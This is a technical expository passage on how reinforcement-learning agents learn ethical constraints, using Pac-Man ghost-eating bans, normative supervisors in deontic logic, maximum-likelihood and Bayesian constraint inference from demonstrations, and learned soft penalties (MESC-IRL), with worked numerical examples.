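$$r_k(t)=\lambda\bigl(r^C(t)+\gamma V^C(s_{t+1})\bigr)+(1-\lambda)\bigl(r^R(t)+\gamma V^R(s_{t+1})\bigr).$$

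A person sets the constraint weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Only the game's points count at 0, and only the learned constraint reward counts at 1. For the move just played, $r^R$ is the reward in game points and $r^C$ is the learned constraint reward. The value $V^R(s_{t+1})$ estimates the points the reward policy would earn from the next state onward, and $V^C(s_{t+1})$ estimates the constraint reward the constraint policy would earn from there.

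The film recommender needs only the rating of the film it has just offered, but in Pac-Man the immediate reward is a poor measure of whether a move was good. Pac-Man loses 1 point whether he steps towards a dangerous ghost or away from it, but stepping towards it leads to a state in which he is much more likely to lose 500 points.

The formula adds two values that cannot both be achieved, because $V^R$ is calculated with the reward policy playing the rest of the game and $V^C$ with the constraint policy playing it. Suppose a move brings Pac-Man next to an edible ghost. $V^R$ then includes the 200 points for eating it, while $V^C$ includes almost no penalty, because the constraint policy would turn away. The penalty counts in full only for the move that eats the ghost. An orchestrator that applied this formula to each position separately might therefore approach a ghost and turn back at the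 last moment, which is risky in a narrow corridor.

*Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a shorter version of the paper, describes how the trained orchestrator behaves at moderate constraint weights. While all the ghosts are dangerous, the orchestrator follows the reward policy. Pac-Man can then play for points without any risk of breaking the rule, since no ghost is edible. Once Pac-Man eats a capsule, the orchestrator switches to the constraint policy until the ghosts recover.

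### A smooth setting with a sudden effect

For each value of the weight $\lambda$, Noothigattu and colleagues trained the orchestrator for 100 games and tested it for another 100. The agent ate many ghosts when $\lambda$ was at most 0.215 and almost none when $\lambda$ was above 0.22.

A simple calculation explains most of this. When Pac-Man is next to an edible ghost, eating it adds 200 game points and subtracts 930 on the learned scale, so the weighted gain is

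$$200(1-\lambda)-930\lambda .$$

The gain from eating a ghost is 87 at a weight of 0.1 and −139 at 0.3. It falls steadily as the weight rises, but the agent acts only on whether it is positive or negative, which changes at a weight of $200/1130$, or about 0.18. Every ghost is worth the same number of points and carries the same penalty, so the agent stops eating all of them at about the same weight.

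The observed threshold is a little higher than 0.18. It would match the calculation if eating a ghost were worth about 260 points instead of 200. The difference may come from other disadvantages of avoiding ghosts, such as leaving the dots behind them uneaten, or from errors in the estimated values.

The change would be more gradual in a game with more variety. If four kinds of ghost were worth 50, 100, 200 and 400 points, with the same penalty for eating each, an agent that could tell them apart would stop eating them at weights of about 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.30, respectively. A real task might offer different rewards for many kinds of violation, and raising the weight would then remove violations a few at a time.

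The threshold also depends on how the researchers scaled the learned weights. Doubling the weights would lower the calculated threshold to 0.10, and halving them would raise it to 0.30. A constraint weight of 0.22 therefore doesn't mean that the rule counts for 22% of the decision. The designer has to find a suitable value by trial, and that value can stop working when the rewards change. If ghosts became worth 300 points, the calculated threshold would rise to 0.24, and an agent trained with a weight of 0.22 would eat them again.

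### Combining policies, rewards or data

Noothigattu and colleagues give several reasons for adding the reward policy instead of always using the constraint policy, which ate only three ghosts in 100 games. People may be good at showing what to avoid but bad at the task itself. Some parts of a task may be too dangerous to demonstrate, or too routine to be worth demonstrating. The agent may also find a better mixture of the two policies than any demonstrator did.

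The experiment hardly tests these reasons, because the demonstrator was a program that played well. The constraint policy averaged only about 100 points below the maximum possible without eating ghosts. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, trained a similar reward-seeking agent on the same maze. It averaged 1,607.6 points and ate 1.74 ghosts per game, so about 1,260 of its points came from the rest of the game. The constraint policy therefore probably played the rest of the game about as well as the reward policy, which left little for the orchestrator to gain. A demonstrator that avoided ghosts but often missed dots would have tested these reasons better.

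Noothigattu and colleagues also describe two ways to combine the aims at an earlier stage. A designer could add the learned constraint reward to the game's reward and train one policy on the total, or record many games by the reward policy, mix them with the constrained demonstrations, and apply inverse reinforcement learning to the whole collection. A setting like $\lambda$ could control the balance in either case. They did not test these alternatives. They preferred to combine policies because an observer can then see which policy is in control at each step and what in the context led to that choice.

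Mixing the data seems the least promising. If Pac-Man eats two ghosts in half the games and none in the other half, the average is one ghost per game, which describes neither player. Combining the rewards does have an advantage, because a single policy can plan for both aims. Each of the orchestrator's two policies learned to play as if it would control the whole game. The reward policy may detour to a capsule to eat ghosts, but the constraint policy then takes over and avoids them. The reward policy may also lead Pac-Man into a corridor between two ghosts just as they become edible, where the constraint policy cannot avoid both.

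### The same ban as a written rule

Neufeld and colleagues use the same maze and the same ban, but they state the ban explicitly in defeasible deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition in which exceptions can override general rules. Their agent first learns to play for points. A separate program, the normative supervisor, then checks the agent's options before every move.

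The ban refers to eating, but Pac-Man can only move in four directions or stop, so the supervisor also needs rules about what counts as eating. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is edible and within one square of the square Pac-Man would enter. This rule is deliberately cautious because the ghost's next move is random. At every step, the supervisor translates the board positions into logical facts, and a theorem prover derives which moves the rules forbid. The policy then picks the best of the remaining moves. If the rules forbid every move, the supervisor lets the policy choose among those that violate the fewest rules.

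| Agent | Test games | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint policy of Noothigattu and colleagues | 100 | 1,268.52 | 0.03 |
| Reward-seeking agent of Neufeld and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,607.60 | 1.74 |
| The same agent with the supervisor | 1,000 | 1,209.86 | 0.043 |

The inferred ban and the written one were about equally effective. Their results, three ghosts in 100 games and 43 in 1,000, are too close to show a difference. The supervisor barely affected the agent's win rate, which was 90.9% without it and 90.7% with it.

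The supervisor also records every situation in which no permitted move exists, so Neufeld and colleagues could see why violations still occurred. In almost every case, two edible ghosts had trapped Pac-Man between them, and in one case a ghost had trapped it in a dead end. The researchers proved that these are the only positions in which Pac-Man has no permitted move. In a later test, Pac-Man ate a ghost without breaking any rule, because the ghost was still dangerous when Pac-Man chose the move that brought them both to a capsule at the same moment.

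Written rules are also easy to change. When Neufeld and colleagues removed the ban on orange ghosts, their agent ate 0.79 orange ghosts per game and no blue ones, without being retrained. Noothigattu and colleagues' system would have needed new demonstrations and new features that distinguish the colours. The logic can also be replaced. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) states the same ban in answer set programming, a different formalism for reasoning with rules, and connects it to the same game.

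### Checking moves and planning ahead

Because the supervisor checks one move at a time, it cannot keep Pac-Man away from positions that lead to a violation later. Neufeld and colleagues tried to solve this by forbidding Pac-Man to eat capsules, since ghosts never become edible without them. The agent then ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. It had not learned that the supervisor would block squares with capsules, so it sometimes stood still in front of a capsule until a ghost caught it.

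*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the theorem prover during training as well. Whenever the prover proves that the agent's chosen action is forbidden, the agent receives a penalty, which the program tracks separately from the game's points. The table shows results from 1,000 test games in a small maze with one ghost.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
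|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Trained for points only, with the supervisor | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Trained with penalties | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Trained with penalties, with the supervisor | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Adding the supervisor to an agent that had never learned the rule prevented all violations but made it play badly. An agent trained with penalties alone learned to plan around the rule but still broke it about once every seven games. The agent with both the penalties and the supervisor won most often and ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, in the same kind of accident with a capsule. A designer could probably improve Noothigattu and colleagues' system similarly by training the reward policy further while the orchestrator is running, so that it learns when the constraint policy will take over.

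### What people supply and what the system can explain

Demonstrations require less explicit knowledge than written rules. A player has to follow the rule but doesn't have to define eating, edible or nearby. Engineers still have to choose the features, pick one of the candidate sets of weights, and find a suitable $\lambda$. For the supervisor, somebody must state the rule and connect each of its terms to facts the program can observe. This is easy for ghosts, but the parent who cannot define "too violent" could not do it for films.

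An agent that learns from written rules still needs good features. Neufeld gave a trained agent explicit permission to eat blue ghosts, but the agent's features recorded only how many ghosts were nearby, not their colour, so it kept avoiding both blue and orange ghosts. With separate features for the two colours, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

The two systems can also explain different things afterwards. The orchestrator's record might show that the constraint policy was in control because an edible ghost was four squares away. It doesn't show why that policy turned left instead of right, and it doesn't state the rule, which an observer has to guess from the four learned weights. The supervisor can report that it blocked a move north because eating ghosts is forbidden and the move would have counted as eating the blue ghost, which was edible and within range.

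This explanation still doesn't cover why eating ghosts is wrong. Neufeld's version adds a reason by deriving the ban from a duty of benevolence. Under its rules, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and nobody who eats a person is benevolent. The ban is the same, but the system can now provide a reason for it. That reason is only as good as the rules people wrote, and neither system can determine whether a ghost resembles a person in any way that matters.

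### A reward that mixes points and penalties

Knoks and Slavkovik question whether the orchestrated agent's behaviour can count as moral. They argue that an action is right or wrong only by some standard. In reinforcement learning, that standard can be a reward function together with the aim of maximising it. Pac-Man's points provide a standard of self-interest, by which a move is right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most points. Morality can require the opposite of self-interest, so it needs a separate reward function.

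The reward that Noothigattu and colleagues learn from the demonstrations includes dots, winning and losing as well as the penalty for eating ghosts, so it is not separate in this sense. The constraint policy maximises this mixture, which is neither Pac-Man's interest nor a moral standard. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the policy's behaviour moral or immoral. They misprint the weight for winning as 0.5507 instead of 0.05507, but their argument does not depend on the size of this weight.

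The mixture makes no practical difference in this maze. On the rescaled weights and without discounting, eating all 97 dots, winning and avoiding a loss are worth about 540 together, while the penalty for eating a ghost is 930. The constraint policy would therefore lose the game rather than eat a ghost. With 300 dots, the total would be about 1,090, and if eating a ghost were the only way to survive at the start of the game, the learned reward would be higher for eating it. The agent would then break the demonstrator's rule just because the maze had more dots.

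The orchestrator also counts the game's events twice, once as points and again as part of the learned constraint reward. Keeping the known game reward fixed and inferring only an additional penalty would avoid this double counting and come closer to the separate function that Knoks and Slavkovik ask for.

### Values in a fixed order

Knoks and Slavkovik think more highly of an approach that gives each value its own reward function from the start. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an autonomous vehicle and the values of safety, achievement (the vehicle's own objective) and comfort. The values have a fixed lexicographic order, so each one only breaks ties left by those above it. The vehicle behaves differently if the order changes.

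Separate functions let us describe a policy as good in one respect and bad in another, as people do when they discuss moral choices. But Knoks and Slavkovik object that the ranking of these functions never varies with the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, though keeping a promise may matter more than giving a child a small benefit. A single ranking of welfare and promises cannot give the right answer in both cases.

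Knoks and Slavkovik also object to treating achievement as an ethical value, because it represents the agent's self-interest. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues never rank achievement first, but they allow it to rank above other values. If the order is safety, achievement, comfort, a vehicle that follows it strictly would give its passengers a very rough ride to arrive one second earlier, as long as the ride was equally safe. Knoks and Slavkovik would find it more natural to rank achievement last, so that the agent picks the most useful of the morally best policies.

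Putting the task last is also risky, as one of Neufeld's tests shows. In the large maze, where the agent could only estimate the value of each move, Neufeld gave the ban strict priority over the game's points. Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not break the rule. The points probably had little effect because, as with estimated permissions, moves almost never tied. In the small maze, where the agent kept a separate value for every state and move, strict priority produced the same policy as a weighted sum. A vehicle that relied on estimated values and ranked its journey last might similarly stay parked, since a parked car is usually safe and comfortable.

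Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan have since developed a system that ranks norms against one another but leaves the task out of the ranking. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) describes a test in which an agent must avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. The agent crosses one dangerous area because it cannot reach the market otherwise. It later does not cross another, although crossing would let it collect more resources. The system calculates how large the penalties must be to minimize violations, so the designer doesn't have to find them by trial and error. Because the system does not treat the task as a moral value, it avoids one of Knoks and Slavkovik's two objections. It only partly answers the other, because norms can have conditions and exceptions, and a designer can switch them off, but the ranking itself does not adapt to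 the case.

### Acceptable conduct and moral agency

The best defence of the Pac-Man system against Knoks and Slavkovik is that it is meant to produce acceptable conduct, not moral agency. Noothigattu and colleagues say that constraints may come from regulations or business guidelines as well as from ethical principles. A parent who bans a film wants the child not to see it and does not care whether the recommender is a moral agent. Neufeld and colleagues explicitly take this position about their supervisor, which they say controls "artificial amoral agents" so that these agents act as a moral agent might.

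On this view, the people who judge the behaviour set the standard, and it doesn't have to appear in the agent's reward. The researchers banned eating ghosts and counted how many the agent ate. The result, 0.03 per game, means the same whatever the learned weights contain. Knoks and Slavkovik accept a similar view for systems that start from written norms. They say that if people stipulate that a set of norms is moral, it is natural to call behaviour moral to the extent that it complies with them.

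The reply works for Pac-Man because the researchers knew the rule and could count violations. It is less convincing when nobody can state the rule, which is when learning from demonstrations is meant to be used. People can still object to particular actions, but the learned reward is then the only general description of the rule. If it mixes the rule with the task, nobody can read the rule from it. For example, the designer of a hospital robot could not tell whether porters had avoided a ward to protect patients' privacy or only out of habit. The designer would need to know this before using the robot in a building where a shortcut leads through a similar ward.

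## Inferring forbidden states and actions from detours

If hospital porters walk round a ward even though cutting through it would save them a minute on every trip, something probably keeps them out. This inference assumes that the task reward, here a preference for short walks, is known.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, apply this reasoning strictly. If a demonstrator always takes the lowest-cost permitted route, every route with a lower cost must break a rule. Their program generates lower-cost routes and looks for a set of forbidden places that blocks all of them while leaving the demonstrated routes open. But people don't always find the lowest-cost route. When human drivers gave the demonstrations in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly forbidden only if its cost was more than 10% below that of the driver's route.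 They assigned a lower probability of being forbidden to routes closer in cost.

A blocked route also shows only that at least one place on it is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the earlier method gives no principled way to tell which one. They rank the possible constraints by how probable each would make the observed behaviour.

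### How probable each route is

For this they need a model of how people choose routes. The maximum entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that people may take any route but that better-paid routes are exponentially more likely. If every action has a certain outcome, a route $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has the probability

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\xi'}e^{\beta R(\xi')},$$

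where the sum runs over all possible routes up to some maximum length. The number $\beta$ describes how carefully people choose. At 0 they choose at random, and as it grows they almost always take the best route. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and the model takes its name from being the most random one that matches the average behaviour observed.

Suppose there are three routes to a goal, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if nothing is forbidden. Nobody in the demonstrations takes the first. If it is forbidden, its term drops out of $Z$, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Every observed trip is then twice as probable as before. In general, if a ban removes routes with a total probability of $p$, and none of the $N$ demonstrations breaks it, then

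$$\frac{P(\text{demonstrations}\mid\text{ban})}{P(\text{demonstrations}\mid\text{no ban})}=\Bigl(\frac{1}{1-p}\Bigr)^{N}.$$

Ten demonstrations therefore favour a ban on the first route by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. The odds that the ban exists are 1,000 to 1 only if the designer gave it a 50% chance beforehand. Scobee and Sastry do treat all sets of constraints as equally likely in advance. A designer who had given the ban a 1% chance would get odds of about 10 to 1.

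The result also depends on $\beta$. Doubling it raises the first route's probability to 0.66, and the same ten demonstrations then favour the ban by about 45,000 to 1. If people chose at random, the ratio would be only 58 to 1. Scobee and Sastry assume that the given reward already has the right scale.

The model avoids the error that ethics shaping led to in the hospital, where everybody took the 10-step corridor to the canteen instead of the 14-step one. If each step loses 1 point, $\beta$ is 1 and these are the only two routes, the model predicts that 98% of people will take the short corridor even if neither is banned. Seeing ten people take it is therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the long corridor is banned as if neither is. Seeing one person take the long corridor is 56 times as likely if the short one is banned as if neither is.

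### Building a list of bans

Scobee and Sastry start from a nominal model, a description of the environment that permits too much. For example, a general model of cars might include speeds of up to 500 km/h, and the method would then infer a limit of 100 km/h on a particular road from demonstrations. The nominal model can also describe an environment as it was before a change. A ban may cover a state, an action wherever it occurs, or a feature, such as anything done on a blue square. The method compares all three kinds of ban by the probability of the routes that each ban would remove.

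Maximising likelihood alone would favour the trivial solution of forbidding everything people never did. To avoid this, a designer could restrict the search to a library of plausible rules or look for the smallest set of bans that explains the behaviour. But as *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) points out, finding the best small set among all combinations is intractable, so researchers instead use greedy methods, which add one ban at a time.

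Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm calculates the share of nominal routes that would include each state, action and feature at least once. It discards any candidate that occurs in a demonstration and forbids the remaining candidate with the largest share. If this leaves some state without a permitted action, the algorithm also forbids every action that leads there. It then recalculates the shares over the remaining routes and repeats the process.

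The algorithm stops when the next ban would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold. It measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated routes and those the model predicts. A ban that removes a share $p$ of the remaining routes reduces this divergence by $-\ln(1-p)$, however many demonstrations there are. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm forbids any unused candidate that would remove more than about 9.5% of the remaining routes.

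The threshold does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so small samples are risky. If 10% of routes pass through a permitted square, ten demonstrations have a 35% chance of all missing it, while a hundred have only a 0.003% chance. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 admits candidates that occur on 1% of routes, and a hundred demonstrations have a 37% chance of missing any given one of these.

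The algorithm comes with a guarantee, which Scobee and Sastry take from the theory of covering problems. After $i$ bans, it has removed at least

$$1-\Bigl(\frac{i-1}{i}\Bigr)^{i}$$

of the probability that the best possible set of $i$ bans would remove. This is 75% for two bans, 70% for three, and never less than 63%.

The guarantee covers only the probability removed, so a ban can still be false. Suppose a bridge and a tunnel are closed, and a roundabout leads only to these two. If both were open, 20% of drivers would take the roundabout to the bridge, 20% would take the roundabout to the tunnel, 15% would reach the bridge by another road, and 15% would reach the tunnel by another road. Forbidding the bridge and the tunnel would remove 70% of routes. The greedy algorithm forbids the roundabout first, because that alone removes 40%, and then the bridge, for a total of 55%, which is within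 the guarantee. It adds the tunnel next. The three bans together fit the drivers' behaviour perfectly, but the one on the roundabout is false. If the bridge reopened and an engineer deleted the ban on it, the car would still avoid the roundabout.

### Tests on grids and with walkers

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid, where an agent that can move in eight directions travels from the bottom left corner to the bottom right and is penalized for distance. Some squares are green or blue. The true rules included a forbidden feature, forbidden actions and forbidden states. With 100 simulated demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm selected only true rules, including at least one of each kind.

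They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging each result over ten sets of demonstrations. Their false-positive rate, the share of selected bans that are not real, fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could fit the data extremely well even though many of its bans were false, so a good fit does not show that the bans are real. Glazier and colleagues' method, which infers penalties instead of bans, performed about as well on the same grid.

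The simulated agents followed the model's assumptions exactly when choosing routes, which made the test easier. Scobee and Sastry therefore also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They divided the floor into squares one foot wide and learned the walkers' reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares because the squares it had already forbidden made routes through them unlikely. It also wrongly forbade three squares elsewhere. A lower threshold would have filled in the obstacle but might have wrongly forbidden more squares.

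This algorithm can never infer a rule that even one demonstration breaks, however many others respect it. That doesn't matter for solid obstacles, which nobody walks through, but people do break rules of conduct. The Pac-Man demonstrations include occasional random moves, and if Pac-Man had eaten a ghost on one of them, the algorithm could not have inferred the rule against eating ghosts. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge the problem and leave it to later work.

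Their formula is also exact only when each action has a single possible outcome. When outcomes are random, it gives a higher probability to routes that earn more reward through luck, as though people could choose how their actions turn out. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) corrects this by modelling only the choices people make at each step, given what they know at that point. In this version, a ban on a state rules out actions that are too likely to lead there. In a test with 100 simulated demonstrations, the first five inferred bans were real. The first few greatly increased the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The sixth ban was false and lay on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered. Real bans outside that area remained undetected.

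### What detours cannot reveal

Some rules cannot be inferred from the demonstrations. In the 9-by-9 grid, moving diagonally up and to the left was forbidden, but the algorithm did not infer this because demonstrators heading right would rarely make that move anyway. Missing the rule does no harm as long as the agent has the same task. If the agent later had to travel in the opposite direction, it would break the rule immediately.

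For similar reasons, demonstrations reveal little about the inside of a forbidden area. Chou and colleagues prove that their method can identify with certainty only an outer layer, no thicker than the distance the agent can cover in one step. Any route to the interior passes through this layer first, so it is forbidden whether or not the interior is. Identifying the layer is enough to keep a wheeled robot out, but a drone might fly over it and land in the interior.

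Several sets of constraints can also fit the same demonstrations equally well. Chou and colleagues illustrate this with a 5-by-5 grid containing a forbidden U-shaped area. There are about 33.6 million ways to mark the squares as allowed or forbidden, and the table shows how many remain consistent with the evidence.

| Demonstrations | Sets left if visited squares are safe | Sets left if every cheaper route is also blocked |
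|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Counting the routes people declined to take is worthwhile, but no further demonstrations could decide between the last three sets. They differ only in whether they forbid the first of two squares, the second or both. Every shortcut that passes through one of these squares also passes through the other, so the evidence shows only that at least one is forbidden. The usual response, which Liu and colleagues describe, is to prefer the smallest set that explains the behaviour. This helps avoid needless bans, but the real rule may well forbid more than the evidence requires.

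A learned ban can also depend on the demonstrator's abilities. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who, to avoid hitting trees, avoids every combination of position and speed that makes a crash inevitable. They prove that a learner can't distinguish these states from the crash itself using safe demonstrations, because a driver who avoids only the crash behaves identically to one who avoids both. Under idealised conditions, the learned constraint contains exactly the states from which failure is inevitable.

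Suppose the demonstrations come from a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared and has no room to steer. At 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres to stop, so the learned constraint forbids driving at that speed within 25 metres of a tree. A car that brakes at 10 metres per second squared needs only 20 metres, so the constraint would make it needlessly cautious. A lorry that needs 50 metres could obey the constraint at 40 metres and still be unable to avoid the tree. The lorry would have to plan ahead using its own stopping distance, just as it would if it knew only where the tree was.

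The most serious errors come from a wrong task reward. Suppose porters prefer the longer, 14-step corridor because it has windows, but the designer assumes that they care only about distance. Each porter who takes it is then counted as evidence that the short corridor is banned, with a likelihood ratio of 56 to 1. Ten porters give a ratio of more than $10^{17}$ to 1, so collecting more demonstrations makes the false rule look more certain.

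Mixing people with different preferences creates the same difficulty. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated travellers who all had to avoid water, though some preferred walking on grass and others on rocks. Their method sorts the travellers into groups and estimates each group's preferences while inferring the shared bans. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, against 0.25 for the older approach, which fixes a single reward in advance. If each square is either allowed or forbidden, that is less than one wrong square per grid against about six. Most of the improvement seems to come from not assuming a wrong reward, since separating the groups contributed little. When the method treated all travellers as one group but still estimated their preferences, the error was 0.027, compared with 0.023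 for two groups in the same test.

Even so, the method forbade some dry squares that nobody had visited. Shah and colleagues report a false-positive rate of about 2%, which appears to be the share of permitted squares that the method wrongly forbade. Scobee and Sastry define the rate as the share of bans that are false, and by that definition it would be about 13%.

### Probabilities in place of a single answer

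Bayesian methods calculate a probability for every possible set of constraints by combining how likely the designer thought it was beforehand with how well it explains the demonstrations. A list of bans alone wouldn't show which ones have strong evidence.

In the earlier example with three routes, suppose the designer initially thinks the first and third each have an independent 10% chance of being forbidden. Everyone observed takes the second.

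| Forbidden routes | Probability of taking the second route | Belief before any trips | After 3 trips | After 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 81% | 39% | under 0.1% |
| Only the first | 0.60 | 9% | 35% | 5% |
| Only the third | 0.375 | 9% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| Both | 1.00 | 1% | 18% | 95% |

After three trips, the greedy algorithm with a threshold of 0.1 would already mark both routes as forbidden. The Bayesian calculation gives only an 18% probability that both are forbidden, and a 53% probability that the first one is. After ten trips the two methods agree.

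With many squares, there are too many sets to list, so Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) sample them in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*. Their program starts from a guess and repeatedly proposes a change, such as marking a permitted square as forbidden. It keeps every change that explains the demonstrations better and some that explain them worse. The share of samples in which a square is forbidden estimates the probability that it is. The program treats violations as penalized but possible, so one careless demonstration doesn't rule out a constraint. It can also learn from fragments of trips, and Papadimitriou and colleagues report that it inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods.

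This method is slow because the program has to work out how people would behave under each proposed set. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) avoids this by asking a person to sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The program then only has to check whether a proposed set ranks the groups in the right order. The bad demonstrations also provide evidence that safe ones lack. For example, a bad trip through just one of the two doubtful squares in the 5-by-5 grid would help show which is forbidden.

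A designer who knows what is uncertain can choose evidence that reduces the uncertainty. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) draws several constraints plausible given the data so far, then requests new demonstrations to help narrow them down. After three trips in the example, the designer would do best to investigate the first route, because its probability is closest to even.

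If no more evidence is available, the designer has to decide which mistake is worse. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user set a confidence level and returns a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. By the same principle, a user who wanted 70% confidence after three trips would forbid only the first route, since there is a 74% chance that nothing else is forbidden. A user who wanted 95% would have to forbid both. Requiring more confidence leads to more false bans.

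Probabilities show how uncertain an inference is when the demonstrations contain little evidence. If ten people took the short corridor to the canteen, a 10% probability that the long one is forbidden would rise only to 12%. But probabilities don't protect against a wrong task reward, because the calculation treats that reward as certain. The designer who overlooked the porters' liking for windows would assign a probability close to 100% to a ban that doesn't exist.

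*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) deals with this by considering combinations of a constraint and a task cost, and counts a state as unsafe only if every combination that fits the demonstrations forbids it. If one of the possible costs included a preference for windows, it would explain the porters' detour without any rule, so the short corridor would not be counted as unsafe. The designer still has to think of that preference in advance or learn about it by asking a porter.

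## Learning penalties and making compromises

The hard-constraint algorithm cannot infer a rule that even one demonstrator breaks, yet people break many rules when enough is at stake. For example, a driver may speed to get someone to hospital. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces each ban with a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. The method is called MESC-IRL, short for maximum entropy inverse soft-constraint reinforcement learning.

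### Fitting the penalties

The method starts from the known task reward $R^N$ and subtracts a penalty $R^R$, which it has to learn:

$$R^C(s,a,s')=R^N(s,a,s')-R^R(s,a,s').$$

The penalty applies to the whole transition from $s$ to the next state $s'$, because moves can fail and take the agent somewhere it did not choose. The penalty is a weighted sum of the transition's features, $\omega^R\cdot\phi(s,a,s')$. The 9-by-9 test grids have 92 features: one for each of the 81 squares, one for each of the 8 moves, and three for colour (blue, green or none).

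Glazier and colleagues use the maximum entropy model and look for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. They change the weights step by step in the direction of the gradient

$$\nabla_{\omega^R}\mathcal L=\sum_{(s,a,s')}D_{s,a,s'}\,\phi(s,a,s')-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[\phi(\tau)],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The first term counts how often the model expects each feature to occur under the current penalties, with $D_{s,a,s'}$ as the expected frequency of a transition. The second is the average count in the demonstrations. If the model expects more visits to blue squares than the demonstrators made, the penalty for blue rises until the two counts agree.

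Suppose the route through a hospital ward takes 6 steps and the route around it takes 10, each step loses 1 point, and 5 of 100 recorded porters cut through the ward. The table shows how the method would adjust a penalty on the ward.

| Penalty on the ward | Share of trips the model expects through it | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | +0.93 |
| 4 | 50.0% | +0.45 |
| 6 | 11.9% | +0.07 |
| 6.94 | 5.0% | 0 |
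| 8 | 1.8% | −0.03 |

The penalty settles at 6.94. The five porters who cut through the ward are the evidence for how serious the rule is. If nobody had cut through, the gradient would always have been positive, because the model always predicts a few such trips. The penalty would then have kept growing until the designer stopped the training.

The gradient can also turn a penalty into a bonus. The porters use the way around the ward more often than the model first expects, so if that route has its own feature, its penalty falls below zero. Starting from zero, the method would end with a penalty of 3.47 on the ward and a bonus of 3.47 for the way around, which together explain the same behaviour. Glazier and colleagues exclude this by defining the penalty as never negative, so a designer has to enforce that limit during training. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement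 Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth recommend the same limit for a related method, because a learned constraint should only discourage behaviour. They say the limit makes the constraint easier to interpret and transfer.

### Separating the rule from the task

Because the task reward stays fixed, the penalty contains only what that reward cannot explain. Unlike the weights learned in the Pac-Man system, it is separate from the value of the task and already on the same scale as the task reward. In 2022, Glazier and colleagues criticised the Pac-Man system because designers cannot extract its constraints and use them elsewhere, and because it does not necessarily optimise both aims together.

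Like the hard-constraint algorithm, MESC-IRL can learn a false rule if the designer gets the task reward wrong. It requires the task reward to be known, and Glazier and colleagues list relaxing this requirement as future work.

It may also be unclear which feature to penalise. If a grid has six blue squares, a penalty of 50 on the colour and a penalty of 50 on each of the six squares predict the same behaviour. The gradient for the colour is the sum of the gradients for the six squares, so its weight grows faster. If all six are equally tempting and every weight starts at zero, the colour ends up with a penalty of about 43 and each square with about 7. If the blue squares move, only the penalty on the colour is still useful.

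### From penalties to probabilities

A penalty of 7 may be large in one environment and negligible in another. To compare environments, and to compare their method with one that infers bans, the researchers convert each penalty into a probability that the transition is constrained:

$$\zeta=\operatorname{sigmoid}\Bigl(\frac{R^R(s,a,s')-\sigma_p}{\sigma_p}\Bigr),\qquad \sigma_p=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_N^2+\sigma_C^2}{2}}.$$

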